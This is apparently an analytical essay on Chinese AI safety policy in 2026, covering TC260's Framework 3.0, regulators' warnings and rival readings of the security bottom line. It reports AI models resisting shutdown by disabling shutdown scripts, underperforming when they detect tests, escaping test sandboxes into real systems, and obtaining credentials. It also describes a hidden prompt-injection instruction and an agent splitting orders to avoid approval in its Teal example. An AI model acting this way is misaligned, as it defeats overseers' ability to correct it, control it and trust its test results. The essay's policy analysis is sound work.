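China's leaders spoke more directly about loss of control that summer. In June, Premier Li Qiang warned at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian that humanity could end up "losing control" of AI if governments delay regulation, according to the OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026).

On 17 July Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In his speech, he asked how people should get along with thinking machines, how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can adapt to the ethical challenges of technology, and how everyone can benefit from AI when the divide between countries keeps growing. The official English text is Xi (2026), *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*.

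On security, Xi said that AI should be a trusted tool. As in April 2025, he called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which he said should prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control". His 2023 initiative used the same phrase.

Xi also seems to have adopted some of the framework's vocabulary. In the official translation he warns of "inherent and secondary risks", which The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* translates as intrinsic and derivative risks. TC260 uses nearly the same words for two of its three classes of risk, and had introduced the derivative class only ten months before the speech. Misuse, which Xi mentioned separately, belongs to the third class. A speech isn't law, but officials who draft rules on these risks can now quote the Party leader as well as a standards committee.

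In the same passage, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) describes this as a repeat of earlier Chinese objections. The target was presumably the United States and its limits on chip exports. DigiChina's *Forum* notes that the two countries had been exchanging cybersecurity measures aimed at frontier models before the conference.

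The complaint is awkward for Xi, whose own concept of national security started with eleven fields. It also came three months after Chinese officials blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes AI agents, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. PolicyCN interprets that decision as a sign that Beijing now considers agents strategically sensitive. Xi could reply that every state may screen foreign investment and that he objected only to pursuing security at other countries' expense, but Washington would defend its export controls in much the same way.

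### The summer incidents and the CAC's warning

In July 2026, escaped OpenAI agents carried out an intrusion that the model-hosting company Hugging Face later investigated. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, bypassed the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

Both incidents weaken the argument that people can contain agents with quotas, permissions and an off switch, because developers and testers had wrongly expected their limits to hold. The second incident also made it harder to treat loss of control as an American problem. Tse told Sixth Tone that many experts at the Shanghai conference feared that threats and potential misuse were developing faster than society's defences.

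On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five kinds of AI risk at a press conference. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reports them as inherent technical flaws, advanced models that escape control, the rapid evolution of agents, misuse, and "technological hegemony". On models escaping control, Wang referred to recent incidents at several large technology companies in which frontier models had reached real systems outside their safety tests.

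In the Chinese report *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), Wang, speaking for the regulator, said that extreme loss-of-control risk was emerging (显现) and called for a high degree of vigilance. This was stronger than the official language of a year earlier, when TC260 had written only that it could not exclude such a future and the strongest statements about extreme risk had come from outside experts.

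Wang treated hijacked agents as a separate problem. An attacker who takes over an agent such as OpenClaw, which can control a whole computer, can use it to spy on its owner or attack other machines. Stronger passwords and safer plugins would help because the harm depends on an attacker gaining control. They would do much less against a model that exceeds its limits without an attacker.

On technological hegemony, Wang complained about export controls and accused unnamed countries of producing false test reports to discredit foreign AI models. The British test of Kimi K3 had just found a problem that the CAC itself considers serious. Governments have reasons to exaggerate the faults of a rival's technology, but Chinese developers publish few safety results that would let anyone check such reports.

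## The third version of the framework, September 2026

TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, 13 days after Wang Lihong's press conference. It launched the framework in the eastern city of Jinan at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a South Korean commentary, reports that 26 research institutes, universities and companies took part in the drafting.

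The five principles, the three classes of risk and the five-level grading carry over from the 2025 version. Most of the new material concerns AI that acts: agents, robots, and models that attack computer networks. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar whom CCTV News interviewed about the text, says that in late 2025 large models went from answering questions to carrying out tasks. An appendix on managing agents takes up nine pages of the Chinese text, three times as many as the appendix on grading.

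### The claim that AI is accelerating itself

TC260 writes in the preface that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend (自加速态势), in which models and algorithms learn and optimise on their own and improve themselves recursively. It adds that people should watch whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

Recursive improvement means that each generation of AI helps to build the next. Its effect on the pace of development depends on whether that help keeps growing. If AI tools doubled the speed of a developer's engineers only once, a model that used to take 12 months would take six, and so would each later model. But if each generation cut the time needed for the next by a fifth, successive models would take 12, 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. The first four would arrive in just under three years and the next three within a single year. A committee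 that revises its list of risks every September would then have three new generations to catch up with that year, and more the year after.

Those figures are invented, and TC260 gives none of its own. Its choice of verb still matters, because in 2024 and 2025 the committee wrote only that it could not rule out a future loss of control, and it now says that self-acceleration has appeared (已显现). Wang had used the same verb for extreme loss-of-control risk two weeks earlier.

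The wording is also close to Zheng Nanning's warning at a conference in July 2025 that AI in charge of its own training could exceed human forecasts and control. A leading academic's concern was therefore in official guidance 14 months after it was raised, though the similarity doesn't prove that Zheng influenced the drafters.

Unlike the sudden "leap" in intelligence that TC260 described in Framework 2.0, self-acceleration can start slowly. People could in principle measure it, for example by tracking the share of a developer's research that AI does and how long each new model takes to develop. Developers hold most of that information, and TC260 doesn't ask them for it in the preface.

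### Models that deceive their testers

The biggest change to the list of risks is an entry called "behaviour that departs from expectations" (行为偏离预期). TC260 warns that a model may break rules to finish a task, obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safeguards. It also warns that a model may deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions. Neither earlier version included deception in its loss-of-control scenario.

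TC260 lists this entry as an inherent risk, alongside hallucination. In 2024, its only passage on uncontrollable AI appeared under ethics. TC260 still classes the broader possibility that AI escapes human control as a derivative risk.

A box in the text gives three kinds of case, which TC260 attributes to industry reports without naming any company:

- Some models refused to stop after a user told them to shut down, and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script so that they could carry on with the task.
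- Some recognised that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done to get a more favourable result.
- Some exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and intruded into real systems outside.

The last kind closely resembles the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* adds a case from Anthropic, in which AI systems under evaluation reached other organisations' systems after a configuration error gave them internet access.

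These intrusions are stronger evidence than tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, because the models reached real outside systems without anyone intending it.

TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges people's ability to control a model, to interrupt it and to trust its test results. Unreliable test results also affect risk grading, because capability is one of the three things that determine a system's grade. If a model can complete 120 of 200 hacking tasks but recognises the test and completes only 40, its developer will record a success rate of 20 percent instead of 60. The system can then end up with a lower grade and weaker safeguards.

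### Open and closed models

Framework 3.0 also goes further on open-weight models than the first two versions. TC260 now writes that people can remove, weaken or bypass these models' safety mechanisms, and that developers cannot update or repair every copy. Sheehan and Singer had criticised the second version for offering little against deliberate misuse of such models.

The same entry lists the faults of closed models: their makers design the safeguards alone, the rules are opaque, outsiders find them hard to audit, and users can't adjust them. These complaints are fair, but the faults of open models are more serious because the maker can't recall a copy that someone has already downloaded and retrained, while the maker of a closed model can still admit auditors later.

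One advantage of China's open models is that defenders can modify them to examine malicious code that a more restricted model would refuse to analyse, though attackers can make the same modification. The Standard reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to analyse the July intrusion after more restricted American models proved less useful.

TC260 lists 17 inherent risks, up from 13 in 2024. One of the additions is synthetic data, which is training material generated by AI. If developers mix too much unchecked synthetic data into the training set, rare information disappears, old errors accumulate and the model may get worse.

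### Agents, robots and automated attacks

The first group of application risks concerns agents, and TC260 divides it into four problems. An agent may have too many permissions, or someone may steal its credentials. It may misunderstand its task, or an attacker may redirect it. The tools it calls may be compromised. Its memory may keep information that should have been deleted, or an attacker may plant false information there.

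The next entry covers robots and other machines with AI. A sensor can misread the surroundings, a model's hallucination can cause a machine to injure someone, and a person cared for by a robot may grow attached to it or be unable to establish who is responsible for an accident. The fourth entry covers groups of machines. In an automated warehouse, for example, one faulty instruction could send dozens of robots into the same aisle and stop the whole site, even though each robot was working normally.

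Wen said agents and robots have their own headings because their actions in cyberspace spill back into the physical world, whereas in the internet era people mostly projected things from the real world into cyberspace. *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（四）* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, makes the same point in more practical terms. A wrong instruction from a chatbot is information that someone can correct, but the same instruction from a system that controls a robotic arm or a door lock may already have caused damage.

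The third group covers cyberattacks. TC260 had mentioned AI-assisted hacking since 2024, and it now distinguishes three ways in which AI could upset network security:

- **Attacks become easier.** Someone with little technical skill can describe an attack in ordinary language and have AI carry it out.
- **Defences fall behind.** Much security software recognises known malicious programs or follows fixed rules, which helps less when AI can change its methods for each target.
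- **Agents attack without orders.** An agent with a legitimate task may form the intention to attack a system and then do so by itself.

The third is the strangest. Suppose an employee asks an agent for last year's sales figures and the server denies it access. The agent might try stolen passwords until one works. Investigators would find no human attacker, only an employee who had asked for sales figures. TC260 writes that in severe cases such behaviour could cause large security incidents without warning.

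That month, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, according to NDTV's *Explained*. His warning was about American models, while TC260's three entries apply to models from any country.

### Export controls as an inherent risk

TC260 still counts foreign export controls among the inherent risks of AI. It accuses "individual countries" of using monopolies and coercive measures to cut off supplies of chips, software, tools and services. Its 2024 complaint was much the same but did not mention services. The addition is timely because in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Biometric Update reports that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the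 models for everyone for 18 days.

Classifying an export ban as an inherent risk is hard to defend under TC260's own definition. TC260 describes inherent risks as technical defects or weaknesses in models, algorithms, data, computing facilities and the environments they run in, whereas an export ban is a government decision. The best argument for including it is that dependence on one supplier is a weakness in a system, just as a hospital with a single power line has a weak electricity supply even if the line never fails. But then the inherent risk is the dependence, which Chinese buyers would also face with a domestic monopoly.

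The entry makes the framework less useful as a neutral technical reference. Foreign engineers could easily accept TC260's description of a model that cheats in tests, but they are less likely to accept that American trade policy is the same sort of problem. The OhmyNews commentary calls the entry the clause most worth noticing, and adds that Appendix 3, on trustworthy AI, includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

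### Sandboxes and rules for catastrophes

Framework 3.0 uses "sandbox" to mean both an isolated test environment and a regulatory tool. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company can use a new product under limits, and officials tolerate some mistakes as long as the company corrects them. TC260 wrote regulatory sandboxes into the first principle, immediately before the sentence on the bottom line, and devoted one of the five parts of the governance chapter to them. It wants them to be flexible, dynamic and controllable.

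The proposal includes entry criteria for each sector and conditions under which participants are exempt from liability. Suppose a hospital tests a robot that delivers medicines. A sandbox might limit it to two wards for six months, with a nurse on each floor who can stop it. Officials would see how it behaves before writing a rule for hospitals nationwide. If the robot gives a patient the wrong drug, the patient's ability to claim compensation would depend on the scope of the exemption. An exemption from fines would still allow a claim, but an exemption from damages would not.

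A regulatory sandbox for agents also depends on a technical sandbox. Limits on where a company may test an agent do little if the agent can leave the test environment, as several did that summer.

In the introduction to its principles, TC260 calls for active study of "consensus rules" on catastrophic AI risk (灾难性风险的共识性准则). It doesn't define a catastrophe there or say who must agree on the rules. The fourth principle suggests an international process, since TC260 names the World AI Cooperation Organization there as an authoritative and open platform for joint work. TC260 calls only for study, so developers don't have to do anything until such rules exist. Companies and governments could eventually set red lines, but the commitment is roughly as firm as the 2024 proposal to study a governance alliance.

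The rest of the governance chapter mostly assigns responsibilities. According to CCTV News's summary, government departments should improve rules, standards and monitoring, while companies should build safety into every step from design to withdrawal. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework, described a three-layer assessment system in which companies test themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators make spot checks. China seems to need the third-party verification and spot checks most, because the police found in 2026 that some companies' practices did not match their written policies.

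### An office agent from design to retirement

*正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), an essay on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, lists the stages of an agent's life that Framework 3.0 covers: design, deployment, instructions, planning, tool use, memory, output and retirement. Under the agent appendix, operators should give each agent a unique identity and the least privilege it needs, have a person approve high-risk operations, and withdraw the agent's credentials and clear up leftover processes when it is retired. OhmyNews compares this to managing an employee who joins, receives authority, asks for approval and eventually leaves.

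A hypothetical furniture maker wants an agent, called Teal, to buy its materials. The company must first decide what Teal is for. Han Kun points out that telling a machine to "complete the purchasing" doesn't authorise it to pick any supplier, promise any price and pay at once. The company therefore limits Teal to 30 approved suppliers and requires a manager to approve any order above 20,000 yuan.

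At deployment, Teal gets its own identity instead of using an employee's account, so the company can tell its actions from everyone else's. Under least privilege, Teal can read stock levels and place orders but can't open payroll files. Even then, having technical access to something doesn't give Teal legal authority to use it. If the purchasing database lets Teal see every supplier's confidential contract, an order for screws doesn't give it the right to read all those contracts.

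In October a manager asks Teal to buy varnish. Huxiu describes systems that turn such a request into a record of who authorized it, how much the agent may spend and when the permission expires. In this case, Teal might be allowed to spend 60,000 yuan until the end of the month. Teal starts to compare prices, and one supplier's web page contains a hidden instruction to send all future orders to an unknown company.

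A well-trained model may not follow the instruction, but the furniture maker shouldn't rely on that. Huxiu treats a model's training as a soft constraint and recommends a separate control layer that checks every action before it happens. The control layer blocks this order because the unknown company isn't on the list, regardless of Teal's assessment of it.

A less obvious weakness of human approval is that a large purchase can be split into orders below the limit. Teal needs varnish worth 57,000 yuan and places three orders of 19,000 yuan each, so no manager sees them. Teal may do this without planning to deceive anyone, because orders finish sooner when nobody has to approve them. The company can close this gap by also limiting what Teal may spend with one supplier in a week.

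If Teal asks another agent to arrange delivery, that agent should receive no more authority than Teal has. It needs an address and a delivery date, for example, but not the power to place orders. Otherwise the second agent could do things the company had barred Teal from doing.

False information stored in memory can cause trouble later. If a forged email in November claims that a supplier has changed its bank account and Teal stores the new number, every later payment to that supplier will use it, even if the email is gone by December. The company needs to know where each stored fact came from and to confirm changes like this with the supplier.

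When the company replaces Teal, it revokes Teal's credentials, including any passwords for suppliers' websites, and looks for scheduled jobs still running. Otherwise a forgotten task could keep ordering varnish every Monday for a table the company no longer makes.

The appendix would prevent many ordinary accidents of this kind. It doesn't settle the harder question of who pays when something goes wrong, since the model, the agent software, a plugin and the purchasing system may come from four different companies. Huxiu considers accountability the least mature part of China's arrangements for agents. Han Kun's lawyers add that companies can't contract out of the duties the law gives them.

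Identity and least-privilege controls also work best when an agent uses only the credentials its owner has issued. TC260 warns in its list of inherent risks that a model may obtain other credentials for itself. The appendix therefore protects much better against carelessness and outside attackers than against a capable model that looks for ways around its limits.

### The bottom line in three versions

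The table below quotes TC260's frameworks, with a direct English translation of the Chinese. Framework 2.0's main sentence covers the same three interests as the 2024 framework's, so the 2025 row shows the heading of its fifth principle, under which human survival first appears.

| Version | Chinese | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 (2024), first principle | 严守安全底线，对危害国家安全、社会公共利益、公众合法权益的风险及时采取措施 | Strictly hold the security bottom line, and take timely measures against risks that endanger national security, the public interest, and the public's lawful rights and interests |
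| 2.0 (2025), fifth principle | 可信应用、防范失控 | Trusted application, preventing loss of control |
| 3.0 (2026), principle 1.1 | 严守安全底线，对危害公众合法权益、社会公共利益、国家安全、人类生存发展的风险及时采取措施 | Strictly hold the security bottom line, and take timely measures against risks that endanger the public's lawful rights and interests, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development |
| 3.0 (2026), principle 1.5 | 推动构建法律法规、技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系，筑牢安全底线，防范滥用恶用，确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 | Promote a system of laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, build a solid security bottom line, prevent misuse and abuse, and ensure that AI always remains under human control |

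In 2026, TC260 added human survival as a fourth interest in the framework's main sentence, connecting it with the bottom line. Wang Yingchun had made that connection in an expert commentary a year earlier, but TC260 had not yet done so itself. TC260 also kept the public's lawful rights, which Wang had left out, so the framework calls for the same "timely measures" in response to a single leaked medical record as to a threat of human extinction.

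The order has changed as well. In 2024 national security came first and the public's rights last, which fits a doctrine that puts political security ahead of other kinds. In 2026 the public's rights come first and national security third. The new order probably follows scale, from individuals to society, the country and humanity, so it doesn't show that citizens now matter more than the state. If the list ran from most to least important, human survival would rank last, which TC260 is very unlikely to have meant.

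Neither order tells an official what to do when the interests conflict. Suppose a security agency relies on a model to find weaknesses in foreign networks, and testers discover that the model has been hiding its abilities from them. Officials might then have to choose between keeping it in use for national security and switching it off to protect human survival.

"Human survival and development" (人类生存发展) also covers more than extinction. An AI system that put half the workforce out of a job might well harm human development without threatening anyone's existence. Read literally, the phrase could cover many of the derivative risks, which include damage to cultural diversity and a widening gap between people who have access to AI and people who don't.

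Principle 1.5 uses "bottom line" differently from principle 1.1, which calls for holding (严守) a line that already exists. In 1.5, people still have to build the line (筑牢), using laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response, the same four things that Xi had asked for in July. This is close to Xi's 2018 image of reinforcing the bottom board of a barrel. On this reading, a country without a working warning system for AI doesn't yet have a bottom line, even if no disaster has occurred.

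Principle 1.5 also names "behavioural loss of control" by agents (智能体行为失控), the term the CAC used when it explained the agent policy in May. Human survival moved from this principle to the first, so the principle about losing control now deals mainly with failures that engineers can test for.

As in 2024, TC260 doesn't say in any of these sentences who must act, and it doesn't connect the duties in its third principle to the four interests.

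### What regulators could measure with it

Wen calls the framework a yardstick (标尺) for regulators. In China Daily's version of the interview, Wen rejects a fixed balance between safety and innovation and says the strength of safeguards should depend on the risks that appear as a product develops. For example, a company might start with light controls on an office agent and add approvals once the agent can make payments.

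The yardstick works fairly well for the practical parts. An inspector could ask the furniture maker whether Teal has its own identity, who approved its orders and what happened to its passwords when it was retired, and could check each answer. The yardstick works badly for the bottom line itself, because the sentence gives no number separating a tolerable risk from one that crosses the line. The entry on deception likewise doesn't state how often a model may mislead its evaluators before the developer has to withdraw it.

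Some Chinese scholars have asked for a more exact definition of the security bottom line. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, uses the Chernobyl disaster as a metaphor for the accident AI policy must prevent. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, Weng (2025) argues that a security bottom line should include safety thresholds, plans for the worst case, and spare capacity so that one failure doesn't bring down a whole system. However, a nuclear regulator can set a limit in units of radiation, but there is no accepted unit for an AI model's tendency to deceive.

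Tests are missing for more ordinary problems too. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, told CCTV News that China urgently needs routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. This is an unusually direct admission, because the centre helped to draft the framework. Without these tests, third parties and regulators can't properly verify a company's results. Li proposes continually changing the content and setting of tests as the technology develops, which should also make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested.

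The framework still carries no penalty, but courts could eventually give it some indirect force. Han Kun's lawyers explain that reasonable care depends partly on whether a company could have foreseen the error. A company whose agent drained a customer's account would struggle to argue that the error was unforeseeable, since TC260 had published a description of the problem in September 2026. Han Kun also warns that a company can't rely on a filing for the underlying model to prove that the finished product meets its legal duties, because the filing may cover a different version, different functions or different test conditions.

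## Rival readings of the bottom line and plans for an AI law, September to December 2026

Over three days in September 2026, three parts of the Chinese state used the phrase "bottom line" about AI, each with different dangers in mind. On 13 September, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote mainly about hostile people and states. TC260 released Framework 3.0 the next day, and on 15 September the Foreign Ministry promised to hold "the bottom line of security". Xi Jinping had used the phrase in July. A Xinhua commentary on his Shanghai speech quotes him calling for a solid security bottom line and for AI that stays under human control.

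| Speaker | Date in 2026 | Wording | Dangers named alongside it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xi Jinping | 17 July | 筑牢安全底线, "build a solid security bottom line" | Misuse, and AI outside human control |
| Chen Yixin | 13 September | 守牢底线, "hold the bottom line" | Subversion, hacking, spying, foreign monopolies, strains on social governance, war |
| TC260 | 14 September | 严守安全底线, "strictly hold the security bottom line" | Harm to rights, the public interest, national security and human survival |
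| Foreign Ministry | 15 September | "bottom line of security" | Abuse, misuse, and AI getting out of control |

### The state security minister's six risks

Chen's ministry runs China's intelligence service and secret police. The essay, *全面筑牢人工智能安全屏障 推动人工智能健康有序发展*, is about building a security barrier around AI. It appeared in the CAC's magazine *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), as Caixin reported that evening.

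Chen begins with Xi's remarks on AI, arranged under eight headings. In the translation by Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, innovation is the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". This is the familiar formula about development and security, and an official from any ministry could have written it. The list of six risks that follows is much more particular. The finance portal JRJ (2026) reprints it in Chinese:

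1. AI affects political security. Hostile forces can cheaply mass-produce deepfakes, articles and fake accounts to spread rumours and wage "cognitive warfare" against China's political system and ideology.
2. AI transforms hacking, because software can now find weaknesses in bulk and link them into an attack.
3. AI makes it easier to steal or leak secrets. Foreign agencies use it to mine data, and Chinese users enter sensitive material into foreign products.
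4. Countries with a lead in AI hold others back through trade blacklists, technology controls, industry standards and closed-source products.
5. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions put pressure on social governance, and the law falls behind.
6. AI changes warfare. Chen's example is the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

None of the six is an AI system that escapes human control. In all but the fifth, the danger comes from people or states, such as a propagandist, a hacker, a spy or a rival government. The fifth comes closest to a fault in the technology itself, but Chen's concerns there are bias, privacy, and who is responsible for a machine's decision. Twelve days earlier, a CAC official had told reporters that extreme loss-of-control risk was emerging.

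Chen supports the political warning with figures on AI use in China. More than 500 million people there had used AI products by June 2026, and daily use had passed 140 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Human censors could not check that much text. It averages about 280,000 tokens per user per day, far more than anyone reads, so software presumably accounts for much of it.

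#### American models in the essay

Chen treats Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that hacking has entered a new phase of "AI versus AI". But Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen does not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Chen also does not discuss China's own hacking, which Beijing routinely denies.

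The technical part of the warning is close to what Western governments believe. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months. Martin reports that known software vulnerabilities had since reached record numbers, though without a matching rise in attacks.

*El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a New York Times report published in Spanish by Infobae, describes two incidents from the week before the essay that help explain Chen's concern. Researchers in California revealed a hacking tool that could take over millions of accounts on WeChat, China's main messaging app. Anthropic said that the Chinese developer Moonshot had passed its users' queries to Claude, including video surveillance linked to the Chinese military. If Anthropic is right, avoiding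 foreign products would not have protected those users, because they thought they were using a Chinese one.

#### What Chen wants done

Chen's remedies begin with the Party's leadership over AI. According to Lianhe Zaobao, he also wants a supervision platform to monitor risks and give warnings, regular safety guides for companies and government departments, and more research on chips and software. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) also lists stronger security reviews and faster work on laws for AI research, development, application and oversight.

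The platform resembles the monitoring and warning systems that Xi has requested since April 2025 and that the NDRC committed to building in summer 2026. Whoever runs it will influence what counts as a warning. An intelligence service would probably look first for foreign interference, while engineers at a testing institute might look for models that hide their abilities.

### The Foreign Ministry and a report on frontier risks

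The Foreign Ministry's statement answered a Bloomberg reporter's question about how China assessed risks such as the use of AI to make biological weapons, according to Beijing Daily (2026). In the reply reported by Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), which does not mention weapons, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China takes the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI seriously, wants to "calibrate" regulation, and will promptly strengthen safeguards against AI getting out of control.

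Guo also called the United Nations the main channel for governing AI. Guo's reading is the broadest of those given in September, and probably the easiest for other governments to accept, because it mentions neither the Party nor the United States. It also commits China to very little. A foreign government could not tell from Guo's answer whether a developer must report a model that gives useful advice on making a virus.

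A report on frontier AI risks published in September is much closer to what the reporter had asked about. Samm Sacks (2026), a senior fellow at the American think tank New America, describes it in an article for the Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan* and links it to the CAC. The report covers attacks on critical infrastructure, including energy, transport and healthcare, as well as a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI. It recommends evaluating systems before deployment, monitoring them and verifying that they are safe. Sacks writes that a reader could easily mistake it for an American or European safety memo.

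Chen's essay and the frontier report both cover threats to infrastructure. In Chen's essay, the attacker is a hostile state or group that uses AI to break into a power company. Someone worried about loss of control also has to consider an AI agent that breaks in by itself. Better network security at the power company would help in both cases. Counter-intelligence would help only against the hostile state or group, and testing agents before release would help mainly against an agent acting by itself.

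### Is regime security the real content?

On one reading, the bottom line protects the Party's rule and the language about humanity is mostly presentation. Halter's *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026) comes close to this view, arguing that the Party worries above all about its hold on the political process. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) makes the narrower claim that Chen sees the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and rivalry.

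Sacks argues that regime security explains only part of China's AI policy. She considers Party control central to that policy, but sees several views of the technology existing side by side. She often hears Western commentators say that American researchers want to protect humanity while China only wants to protect the Communist Party, and she thinks this claim gives opponents of regulation in the United States an excuse.

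#### Evidence for the regime-security account

The order of Chen's list supports this account. His position does too, since he commands an agency with far more coercive power than a standards committee. China's rules also support it, because the test for chatbots begins with political content and omits weapons and loss of control. Sacks herself accepts that the government's review is mainly meant to check that models follow censorship rules.

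Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told the Times that Chen was drawing a red line before talks with the United States. Gao thinks Beijing will never trade political security or control over data for an international safety agreement. Such a refusal would seriously limit cooperation, because joint testing usually requires each side to reveal something about its models.

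Halter is less convincing in saying that Chinese leaders and technology bosses have kept quiet about runaway AI, though the claim is fairer about the bosses. Premier Li Qiang warned of "losing control" in June, Xi asked for human control in July, and the CAC warned about escaping models on 1 September.

#### Evidence for several views

The companion chatbot rules are strong evidence that regime security is not the Chinese government's only real concern about AI. They bind companies, and Sacks presents them as a response to chatbots that could lead users to self-harm or suicide. Many Chinese technology companies told her in the summer of 2026 that they were worried about complying, and some had removed their AI agents from app stores. A government that only wanted to look responsible could have done so with much less burden on companies.

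Sacks also writes that taxi drivers in Wuhan brought the issue of jobs to the leadership's attention when they protested against Baidu's driverless taxis, and that courts around the country ruled for people who had lost their jobs to AI. She attributes part of this to the Party's need to keep power by responding to the public. So even a rule that protects workers can serve the regime, which makes the regime-security account very hard to disprove.

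Asking what the state does is more useful than asking why. A Party that wants to control everything has good reason to fear a machine that nobody controls. Political security and public safety can also overlap. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told the Times that a deepfake of Xi making an announcement could cause chaos. If the false announcement closed the banks, ordinary savers would suffer along with the Party.

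The evidence that these views compete inside the state is weaker. The difference could reflect a division of labour, since an intelligence minister naturally writes about spies. Three agencies had likewise each warned about a different danger from the OpenClaw agent in early 2026. The CAC also seems willing to promote both readings. Chen published in its magazine, and a day later the framework it guided added human survival to the bottom line.

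A real conflict between the two aims would be better evidence of which one ranks higher. For example, the ministries might have to decide whether a developer should give foreign testers access to a model that has broken out of its sandbox. If political security always wins such disputes, Gao is right about what matters most, even if many officials sincerely worry about loss of control. Political security probably ranks first, based on the evidence from 2026, but the other concerns already affect binding rules.

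### Why Beijing rejected a slowdown

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow development of advanced models. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Beijing rejected the proposal within two days, although Chinese officials were warning about some of the same dangers.

The main reason was that the proposal treated China as a rival to hold back. According to the Hong Kong news service etnet, Amodei wrote that he did not want China to step on the accelerator while the United States braked. He wanted companies, the United States and other democracies to coordinate. The Times reports that he also backed limits on selling powerful chips to China and other measures to slow its progress enough to widen the American lead.

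An editorial in the state-run China Daily, quoted by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, called the three executives' remarks a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared their plan to a club that wrote its rules before announcing the guest list. The Global Times, a Party-run tabloid, argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. EFE's *China se opone a narrativas de amenaza o confrontación* (2026) reports that Guo said on 14 September that "threat narratives" and malicious competition would only hinder global governance.

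Guo's complaint was a little awkward, coming the day after Chen had named two American models as signs of a threat. But Chen's essay also explains the objection, because its fourth risk is that countries that lead in AI will cite national security to restrict other countries' technology. In that view, a slowdown combined with chip controls is itself one of the dangers of AI.

China's leaders also want growth and are trying to put AI into every industry. According to CNA, Chinese policymakers generally see AI as powerful but governable through standards, regulation and state oversight. If they are right, a slowdown would give up economic benefits to avoid a danger they could manage anyway. The case for waiting is stronger if testers cannot reliably detect a model that hides its abilities.

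Beijing accepts some delays. In 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules, and several launched major products once the rules took effect. That delayed the public release of finished products, whereas Amodei was proposing to slow the development of the models themselves.

The objection to American terms is fair, since a country has little reason to join a plan designed to widen its rival's lead. The objection would be much weaker against a slowdown that applied equally to both countries. Guo instead proposed a global framework based on broad consensus, which could take years to negotiate while developers keep training new models.

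### Steps towards binding law

Five measures from the last four months of 2026 could make parts of the bottom line more enforceable, though most are at an early stage.

| Measure | Latest step | Effect on companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supreme People's Court opinions | Issued on 7 September | Guide courts in applying existing law |
| Party-state guidelines | Issued in October | Set a direction for the ministries |
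| Comprehensive AI law | NDRC promised faster work on 3 November | None yet |
| Ethics standard for humanoid robots | MIIT proposed it on 2 December | Mandatory if adopted |
| World AI Cooperation Organization agreement | Draft decision on ratification reviewed on 4 November | None directly |

#### The court opinions

The Supreme People's Court published its first comprehensive guidance on AI disputes on 7 September. These opinions guide judges in applying existing laws, such as the Civil Code. Greenberg Traurig's *China Newsletter* (2026) explains that they are neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation.

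A person who sues over harm from AI normally still has to show that the defendant was at fault. Judges should consider how the system was supposed to operate, how autonomous and transparent it is, the scale of the risk, and what precautions were technically feasible. They should also ask whether the user could have foreseen and controlled the harm.

Suppose an AI agent deletes all of a clinic's appointments. The agent's maker has a better defence if it limited the agent's permissions and has records to prove it. If the clinic switched those limits off, it may be responsible for its own loss. The opinions therefore give companies a financial reason to adopt precautions that the framework only recommends.

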